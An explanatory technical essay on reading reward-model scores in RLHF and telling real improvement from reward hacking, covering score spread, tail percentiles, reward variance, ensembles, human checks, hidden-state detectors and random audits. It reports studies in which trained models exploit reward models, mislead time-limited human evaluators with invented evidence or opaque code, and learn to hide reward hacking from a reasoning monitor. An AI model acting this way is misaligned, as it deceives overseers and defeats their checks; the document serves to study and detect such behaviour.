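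*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) kept selection and evaluation separate by using CometKiwi only to choose among translations and evaluating the results with five other metrics, along with human ratings for English to Japanese. Using a different metric is not always enough, because related metrics can share biases. In Pombal and colleagues' filtering experiment, a second version of xCOMET, which compares translations with a human reference, also gave its highest score to the model trained on data that xCOMET had selected.

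## What can the spread of scores show?

Developers sometimes report a standard deviation beside the mean score. When calculated over all the scores, it combines the spread among responses to the same prompt with the differences in average score between prompts. Readers may take a small standard deviation as a sign that the model is consistent, but only the spread within a prompt shows how much the answers to one question vary.

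### Splitting the variance

If every prompt has the same number of responses, the variance of all the scores splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' mean scores.

Suppose two language models each answer two prompts twice. Model A scores {3, 3} on the first prompt and {1, 1} on the second, while model B scores {3, 1} on both. Both models have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but A's scores vary only between prompts and B's vary only between answers to the same prompt. Asking A the same question again gets an answer with the same score, while B's next answer may score 2 points higher or lower.

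The reward model's arbitrary offset on each prompt affects only the between-prompt part. Adding 2 to every score on the second prompt, or subtracting 2, would leave the fit to the preference data unchanged, but it would change the total standard deviation:

| Change to scores on the second prompt | Total standard deviation, A | Total standard deviation, B | Within-prompt standard deviation, A | Within-prompt standard deviation, B |
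|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

The offsets a reward model adds to each prompt's scores can change whether language model A looks more or less steady than language model B. Testing both models on the same prompts doesn't fix this, because the offsets cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other, but not when one total standard deviation is subtracted from the other. Within-prompt spread avoids this problem, as long as the same reward model scores both models.

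### The between-prompt variance share

The between-prompt variance share is the part of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

share = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance).

The share of score variance that lies between prompts is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. With real data, prompt means also differ by chance. If each prompt has k responses, chance adds 1/k of the within-prompt variance to the variance of the means. Researchers subtract this amount, so the estimated share can be slightly below zero.

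Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the spread in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models but −0.01 for the human ratings. On the original HelpSteer data, it was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 scorers and 0.26 for the human ratings. Random disagreement among raters lowers the human share, but correcting for it raised it only to between 0.32 and 0.42 on HelpSteer and left it at about zero on HelpSteer2. Much of the reward models' between-prompt spread is therefore absent from the human ratings. A high share doesn't prove that a reward model is bad, though, since the choice of offset for each prompt's scores can set the share anywhere from 0 to just below 1.

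A scorer can also look more useful than it is when much of the variance in its scores comes from differences between prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), these differences made up 74% of the variance in an AI judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the oracle scores that stood in for true quality. The judge and the oracle largely agreed on which prompts had better answers overall, but their correlation within a prompt was only 0.27. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt.

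### What a narrow within-prompt spread can mean

If all the responses to a prompt get nearly the same score, they may really be about equally good. But the policy may instead have converged on one template, or the reward model may no longer separate responses that differ in quality. To find out, a developer can check whether the responses differ in content and ask people to compare them:

| Do the responses differ in content? | Do people find some clearly better? | Likely explanation |
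|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Steady quality |
| Hardly | No | One template |
| Yes | Yes | The reward model doesn't separate them |

The spread of scores does not show whether the responses are good, because there is no spread when every response scores equally high or when every response scores zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies prompts on which every response earns the same high reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that got zero reward at 70% of its training steps on competition mathematics.

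Preference training can make a model's responses better and more alike at the same time. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to each prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's win rate on a test of general instructions rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the average number of distinct answers in repeated samples fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct four-word phrases fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so a check for repeated wording would have missed the change. The higher quality didn't require this loss of variety, because when the team also rewarded responses for differing in meaning from the others, the model reached a win rate of 55.2% with 5.49 distinct answers.

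Convergence can also begin before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each training stage and measured how much 16 responses to a prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned from example responses, and only another 4% in preference training. The chat version lost 38% and 23% in the same two stages. In story writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

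Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated out these mistakes by measuring diversity among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so training had mostly removed wrong answers. In mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, 83% did. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) likewise counts variety only among valid responses. By that measure, preference-tuned models are more diverse than base models, because more of their responses are valid.

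The preference data may themselves favor conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to choose responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would still push a policy towards conventional answers.

Score spread is a poor substitute for measuring the variety of responses directly. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), which trained models to act in environments such as the puzzle game Sokoban, the variance of rewards had a rank correlation of only −0.14 with the randomness of the model's output. Automatic similarity measures have problems too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses had converged, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026)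 found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas exceed that threshold because they answer the same prompt. A developer who measures similarity should also read some of the responses.

### When the scorer hides the differences

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term score saturation for when a scorer gives many responses the top mark despite clear differences in quality. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated translations one at a time, it gave the top mark to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the test set. When it rated all the candidates for a sentence together, the range was 22% to 40%. For difficult idioms and slang, the team paired an expert's translation with one from a weaker model. Gemini gave the expert's translation the higher score 51% of the time when it rated the two separately and 89% when it rated them together.

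The wording of a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. In *CogEvol* (2026), a judge rated the scientific correctness of 500 AI-generated learning pages. The share of pages that got the top mark fell from 91% to 3% when the same pages were rated with revised instructions. The wider spread is an improvement only if the scores still agree with human judgment, since adding random numbers to the scores would also widen it.

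Combining several qualities into one score can also narrow the spread, because a response's strength on one quality may offset its weakness on another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured a variance among 16 responses to each prompt of 0.10 for the combined rubric score and 0.18 for completeness alone.

### What a wide spread can mean

A wide within-prompt spread may mean that a model answers the same question well on one try and badly on the next. It may also mean that the responses vary in something else that raises the score, such as length, so that two equally good answers can be several points apart. If people comparing high- and low-scoring responses have no consistent preference, the spread is not evidence of uneven quality.

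Some of the spread in a prompted judge's scores comes from randomness in the judge. A scalar reward model normally returns the same score every time for the same text, but a language model that writes out a verdict may not. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models score the same responses 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to the judges' randomness. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging ten independent scores per response would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.19 points.

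### How bad are the worst responses?

Even when scores are perfectly comparable, their mean and standard deviation give little information about rare failures. Suppose half of model C's responses score 1 and half score 3, while model D scores 2.10 on 99% of its responses and −7.95 on the other 1%. Both models have a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
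| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| 5th percentile | 1 | 2.10 |
| Average of the lowest 5% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Average of the lowest 1% | 1 | −7.95 |

The mean and standard deviation set only a loose limit on how many responses can score far below the mean. At most 1/(1 + k²) of the scores can lie k or more standard deviations below it. For three standard deviations, the limit is 10% of responses, whereas the share in a normal distribution is only 0.13%. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, a developer can't tell which figure is closer to the true share.

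Low percentiles give some of the missing information. A 5th percentile of 1 means that about 95% of responses score at least 1. But the 5th percentile can miss failures that occur in fewer than one in twenty responses, and in the table it makes model D look safer than model C. The average of the lowest 5% of scores reflects D's failures because it includes every score below the cutoff. Both statistics need a large sample. If 1% of responses fail, a developer needs about 300 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

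The lowest 5% of a pooled set of raw scores may come mostly from prompts with low offsets, whatever the quality of the answers. A developer can avoid this by finding a low percentile for each prompt, then comparing two models' averages of these percentiles over the same prompts. This requires many responses per prompt. With fewer, the developer can instead subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt from each score, then take a low percentile of all the differences.

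Comparing low percentiles before and after training can reveal a problem that the mean does not show. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, if a reward model measured quality perfectly, the best policy under the usual objective with a KL penalty would match or exceed the reference model at every percentile of quality. If the mean human rating rises while the 5th percentile clearly falls, either the reward model has errors that matter or training has not reached that best policy.

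A developer who checks only the low percentiles of reward model scores will find only responses that the reward model itself scores low. Responses with invented citations that the reward model overrates will be among the highest-scoring, so a developer should read samples from both ends of the range, and may also look for responses on which several reward models disagree.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

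Within-prompt spread also affects how fast a policy can learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt. An equivalent definition uses two independent responses, y and y′:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may score sensible answers far above gibberish but give all the sensible answers nearly equal scores. Its reward variance is then high for a policy that often writes gibberish and low for one that rarely does.

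Since reinforcement learning favors responses that outscore the alternatives for the same prompt, it changes the policy very little if all the likely responses score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts, using the starting policy. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

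Because this is a lower bound, it doesn't guarantee that high variance leads to fast learning. But *MMR1* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the expected improvement from an update with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is at least proportional to the reward variance.

Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slow. Suppose three equally likely responses should score 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. It ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the correct scores, so the minimum training time is almost 14 times as long. Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The reward model only has to score one good response far above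 the rest, and the starting policy has to produce that response often enough. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 would restore the variance in this example, but it would also enlarge the noise in the gradient, which training estimates from samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the researchers' results. GRPO rescales automatically by subtracting the prompt's average score from each score, then dividing by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. Responses scoring 2.00 and 2.02 then get the same weights in training as responses scoring 1 and 3. Li and colleagues left out this division because it amplifies noise, but *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that it can speed up learning under certain conditions. No rescaling helps when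 all the scores for a prompt are identical, and *What Broke & Why* recommends tracking how often that happens.

### The experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from other models, all labeled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

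| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

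The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the ground truth reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

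After one pass, the increase in ground truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

The team also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench. It had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not the largest gain in ground truth reward.

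Reward variance measures how easily a policy can learn from a reward model, not how good its responses are. A policy that always gives the same answer has a reward variance of zero, whether that answer is excellent or terrible. Variance may fall during training because the policy now produces mostly high-scoring responses.

A formula in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, shows how learning speed and quality are related. After a small training step of size η, the average of any feature f of the responses changes by about

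η × Cov(f, score),

where Cov is the covariance within prompts. If f is the score itself, this is η times the reward variance, which gives the rise in proxy reward. If f is true quality, the change depends on how closely the score follows quality within each prompt. A wide spread caused by length speeds up the growth of responses but improves them only as far as longer responses are better.

Before starting 54 training runs, the team estimated this covariance from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and used it to predict the effects of editing a reward model. The forecasts agreed across starting policies on 20 changes in formatting features, and all 20 were in the right direction. The predicted ranking of the edits by how much unearned score the policy would gain over the first 30 steps had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By step 200, however, the ranking of the experimental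 edits had reversed, so a developer would need to measure the covariance again as the policy changes.

The formula covers small steps, but over longer training it matters which responses the reward model separates. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that a policy can stall on mediocre responses if it produces them more often than excellent ones. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre responses low scores can then speed up real improvement. The team also adjusted accuracy for how harmful each ranking error was to training. The adjusted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

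## How can a real improvement be told from an exploited score?

A policy's score on the reward model that trained it can rise because the responses improved or because the policy exploited the reward model's errors. To tell which happened, a developer needs evidence that was not optimized during training. There are several kinds, and each misses some forms of exploitation.

### A second reward model

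The easiest check is to score the old and new policies' responses with a second reward model that was not used in training. If the training reward model's score rises much more than the second model's, on a common scale, the new policy has probably exploited the training reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, treats this gap as a measure of overoptimization.

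The check works only to the extent that the two reward models make different errors. Suppose again that quality and each reward model's error are normally distributed with equal variance, so a training score 2 points above average means only 1 point of extra quality. If the two errors are independent, the second score is also 1 point higher, which matches the real improvement. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score is 1.5 points higher and overstates the improvement by half. If the errors are identical, it is 2 points higher, the same as the training score, so the check can't detect the overstatement.

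Reward models often share errors, because many start from the same base model or learn from the same preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of sharing a base model. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than reward models from other runs did. Two reward models from different runs picked different responses from the same 16 on more than half of the prompts.

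A similar problem arises when the reward models used for training and evaluation learn from the same preference data. The team evaluated its trained policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases where the win rate fell as policies moved away from their starting point, so the T5 reward model had probably overestimated the gains.

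In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models that jointly score each response, could prevent exploitation. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest one, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If four reward models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 11, the average is 3 but the lowest score is still 1, so a policy trained on the lowest score gains nothing by exploiting one reward model.

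The team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, averaging led to overoptimization, but the other two methods did not. In PPO, those two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also limited how much the policy improved.

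Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons against the starting policy, as judged by the larger T5 reward model. An ensemble from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs won 90%. But the ensemble members still shared some errors. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Comparing reward models can therefore reveal errors that only some of them make, but not errors they all share.

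The arbitrary offset on each prompt also causes a problem. If one reward model's scores on a prompt are all 5 points below the others', its score will nearly always be the lowest, whatever the response. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

More recently, Wang and colleagues, whose capture index gives the share of a proxy gain that gold reward does not match, measured how much reward models favor policies from their own family. They built policies and reward models from Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and trained all the reward models on the same preference pairs, in which a third of the responses came from each family. Relative to gold reward, reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did, partly because reward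 models overrate text to which their own base model assigns high probability.

This premium existed before any optimization and hardly changed as best-of-n went up to 256 samples. Reinforcement learning against a reward model from the same family didn't produce noticeably more exploitation either. A constant premium cancels when a developer compares a policy with its own starting point, but not when a developer uses a Qwen reward model to compare a Qwen policy with a Llama policy. In that case, a lead of 0.1 standard deviations for the Qwen policy could come entirely from the premium. The amount of preference data affected exploitation much more. In best-of-64, the average capture index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

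### Fresh human comparisons

Reward models are supposed to predict what people prefer, so the most direct check is to have people compare the old and new policies' responses. Raters see both responses to the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which is which. With about 400 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 5 percentage points on either side of the win rate. Human comparisons exposed the overoptimized Reddit summaries in 2020, but those summaries were obviously bad. Raters are less reliable when a policy has learned to make wrong answers convincing.

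Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from a reward model trained either on votes from Chatbot Arena or on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Paid evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

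| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the rise in approval came mostly from persuasion. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. When the researchers used actual correctness as the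 reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Convincing errors can also fool a developer who spot-checks a few responses, but people can find such errors if they have enough time. Three to five people per question, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for the passages. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from fewer comparisons by raters who have time to check the facts. The experiment used small models from 2023 and tight time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

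### Rescoring edited responses

Controlled edits can test a reward model before training and can also show where a trained policy's gain came from. The developer removes a suspect feature from the policy's responses, then scores the edited versions with both the training reward model and an independent one. Suppose a response scores 2.0 on the training reward model and 1.0 on the independent one, on a common scale. If removing its headings and bullet points lowers the first score to 1.5 and leaves the second at 1.0, formatting accounts for half of the original gap between the two scores.

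To use this method, a developer first has to know what to remove. Wang and colleagues searched for pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward. A language model described how the responses in 228 such pairs differed, and the team sorted the descriptions into 25 categories. Closing summaries looked like a typical exploit, since in 91% of the descriptions about them, the response with the higher proxy reward was the one with the summary.

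When the responses were rescored without their summaries, the average gap between proxy and gold reward was wider in most cases, because the summaries had raised gold reward more than proxy reward. A feature common in overrated responses may therefore not be what makes them overrated.

The edits also need checking. One of the team's rules was meant to find text addressed to the grader, but all 20 of the matches the team inspected were legitimate content. Another rule was meant to delete disclaimers, and 87% of the sentences it deleted were disclaimers. Rules like these also reach only surface features, such as headings, and no simple rule can recognize an invented fact. Together, the team's eight rules explained 6% to 30% of the unearned score after reinforcement learning.

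A developer can run similar tests during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the formatting of some responses and damages the meaning of others, then compares how much each kind of change affects the score. The method flags checkpoints where the score seems to depend more on form than on content.

### Signals inside the models

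Other methods examine hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. A good response and one that exploits the reward model can get the same score but have different hidden states. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a small network, the auditor, to use the reward model's hidden states to tell the two apart. The auditor needs examples of exploitation, which are hard to collect because even a policy trained to exploit the reward model sometimes earns a high score with a good response. The method therefore looks for responses that have both an unusually high reward and hidden states that don't fit the usual differences between preferred and rejected responses.

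Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for outliers instead. They train a reward model to keep as little information about a response as possible while still predicting which response people prefer. They then measure how far each of the trained policy's responses lies from the starting policy's responses in this compressed representation. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

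D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s represents the new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses. It counts a deviation as larger if it is in a direction in which the starting responses hardly vary. The method flags a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A share of flagged responses far above 1% is then a warning sign.

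In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, exploiting responses appeared as outliers, while the trained policies' normal responses stayed close to those from before training. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer would have to train a special one to use this pattern. GPT-4 identified the exploiting responses based on common patterns of exploitation, so the tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

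The policy's hidden states may also help distinguish real improvements from exploited scores. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses with more similar hidden states tended to get closer reward model scores. On average, hidden states were also less similar between a preferred and a rejected response than between two responses with the same label, especially in the deeper layers. These results link hidden states to preferences and scores, but they don't show that a detector could use them to tell responses that exploit the reward model from good ones.

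Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a reward hacking detector that works while a model is still writing. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which 0% to 100% of the examples showed reward hacking, but trained the detector using only the 0% and 100% cases. It estimates the probability of hacking at each token in several layers, averages the estimates, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

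The researchers compared these flags with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged responses are exploiting and the detector flags most exploiting responses. The score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models whose training data included at least some hacking examples. But these models learned hacking by imitating examples, whereas a policy trained with a reward model finds exploits by trial and error.

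Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of a flawed reward. A developer should therefore test a detector on exploitation that arose in ordinary training before relying on it.

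Training a model against a detector can also make the detector useless. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes an experiment in which a monitor checked coding models' written reasoning for reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, models learned to keep exploiting the tasks without revealing it in their reasoning.

### Tasks with checkable answers

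With an answer key or a thorough set of tests, a developer can measure correctness without relying on anyone's impression. This is how Wen and colleagues knew that approval had risen but correctness had not. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of those tests, but its error was easier for evaluators to spot, so a developer who trusted them would have preferred the worse program.

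Honesty can also be checked in some cases. Any specific answer to a question about a law that doesn't exist must be false, so the made-up laws and novels that Wang and colleagues used clearly exposed invented details. A developer can easily write such questions for most subjects.

The main weakness of checkable tasks is that they are narrow. A check of the final answer doesn't cover the reasoning, so a lucky guess with a made-up explanation gets the same score as a sound derivation. A higher mathematics score also doesn't show that a policy gives better advice or writes better letters. If the policy was trained on the test questions or very similar ones, even the gain in correctness may be misleading.

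Developers could also use checkable tasks to decide when to stop training. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run when its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row, then keeping the best checkpoint. In their simulations, this rule caught 99% of exploiting runs and stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. But the researchers generated the training curves themselves, and the outside score peaked and then declined in every exploiting run. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, gold reward leveled off while proxy reward kept rising, so a rule that requires a decline might have let the exploitation continue.

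### Random audits during training

Independent checks can also become part of the training reward. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing a random share of training responses. An unaudited response received the usual proxy reward. An audited response received its gold reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance:

reward = gold reward − F × max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − tolerance).

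F sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the tolerance is 0.7 and a response has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8. The proxy reward exceeds the gold reward by 1.2, which is 0.5 more than the tolerance. With F at 5, the response receives 0.8 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.7. With F at 50, it receives 0.8 − 50 × 0.5 = −24.2.

The team trained its 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy and varied the audit rate. In the runs with fines, it set F so that the audit rate times F was always 1. The gold reward was no longer a neutral measure because it was now part of training, so the main outcome was the win rate against the starting policy on 300 prompts, as judged by two Gemma models.

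| Share of responses audited | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0 (no fine) | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| All | 0 (no fine) | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. For each tenfold increase in the audit rate, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). One likely reason is that rare, very large fines let a few responses dominate each training update. A different training algorithm might handle such fines better. Frequent audits also give the policy more gold reward to learn from, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because auditing 5% of responses without fines raised the win rate by only 1.4 points.

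The 2% audits halved the capture index but hardly changed the win rate. Final gold reward was close to what it was without audits, and the index fell mainly because proxy reward rose less. A lower capture index can therefore mean that the policy exploits the proxy less, even if its responses are no better.

Two common remedies did worse than using no audits. A length penalty shortened responses to an average of 152 tokens and gave a win rate of 60.4%. Using the lower of two scores from reward models of different families gave a win rate of 61.4%, and responses grew to 728 tokens.

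The experiment tested one small policy with one proxy and used a pair of reward models as the auditor. Human audits at these rates would be expensive. Each run generated about 307,000 training responses, so auditing 5% of them would require people to rate about 15,000.

### Is the gold standard only another proxy?

An objection to all of these checks is that they compare one imperfect measure with another. A gold reward comes from a reward model, a judge is a language model, and people can be misled.

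Wang and colleagues measured how closely their standards agreed. On 444 pairs of responses, the two reward models behind the gold reward preferred the same response 91.4% of the time, but both are Skywork models from the same series, so they may share errors. The two Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward about 86% of the time. A fifth evaluator, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed with it on 87.0% of the pairs where it reached a verdict. Claude Haiku often chose a response by its position, regardless of content, and counting those pairs as half agreement lowers its figure to about 79%.

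An evaluator can be useful even when its figures are as far from perfect as these. In the earlier calculation, half of the variance in the second reward model's scores was error, yet its average gain was exactly right when its errors were independent of those in the training score. An evaluator's usefulness depends mostly on whether it makes the same errors that the policy learned to exploit.

Agreement between evaluators on ordinary responses can't show whether an improvement is real, because training may produce responses that several evaluators misjudge in the same way. A better test is whether they still agree on the trained policies' responses. On 556 pairs from the audit experiment, Claude Haiku agreed with the two Gemma judges on 85.9% and 88.3% of the pairs it decided, about as often as the Gemma judges agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but language models may all mark the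 same confident falsehood as correct, and hurried people may do so too. Only an answer key or a careful check against sources would reveal the error.

The objection is therefore a good reason to be specific about what improved. Other people can test claims such as "raters with ten minutes per response preferred the new model" or "the new model answers more factual questions correctly." They can test "quality improved" only if the developer also explains how it was measured.

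### A reporting protocol

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a high reward model score is not enough and calls for held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, asks developers how they chose their baselines, how they checked that the scorer was reliable, and how they looked for exploited shortcuts. For a claim that a reward model score shows improvement, a developer could report the following:

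| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Its version, base model and training data, and whether it trained the policy, filtered data or chose the checkpoint |
| Normalization | Any constants applied to the scores, and the responses used to calculate them |
| Paired differences | The mean and median difference per prompt, with a 95% interval, on prompts not used in training |
| Win rate | The share of comparisons won, who or what judged them, and how ties count |
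| Within-prompt spread | The standard deviation among several responses to the same prompt, for both policies |
| Low percentiles | The 5th percentile for each prompt, averaged over the same prompts for both policies |
| Length | The average length before and after, and the win rate among pairs of similar length |
| KL divergence | The distance from the reference model in nats, and the weight of any penalty |
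| Independent evaluator | Its base model and training data, its result, and its agreement with people on the new policy's responses |
| Highest-scoring responses | What readers found in a sample of them after checking the facts |

The developer should choose the evaluators and prompts before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could try five evaluators and report only the most favorable one. Wang and colleagues fixed their main analyses in advance and published a log of later changes, noting what data they had seen when they made each change.

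A low KL divergence doesn't rule out exploitation. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey that a policy can adopt an exploit, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the total divergence.

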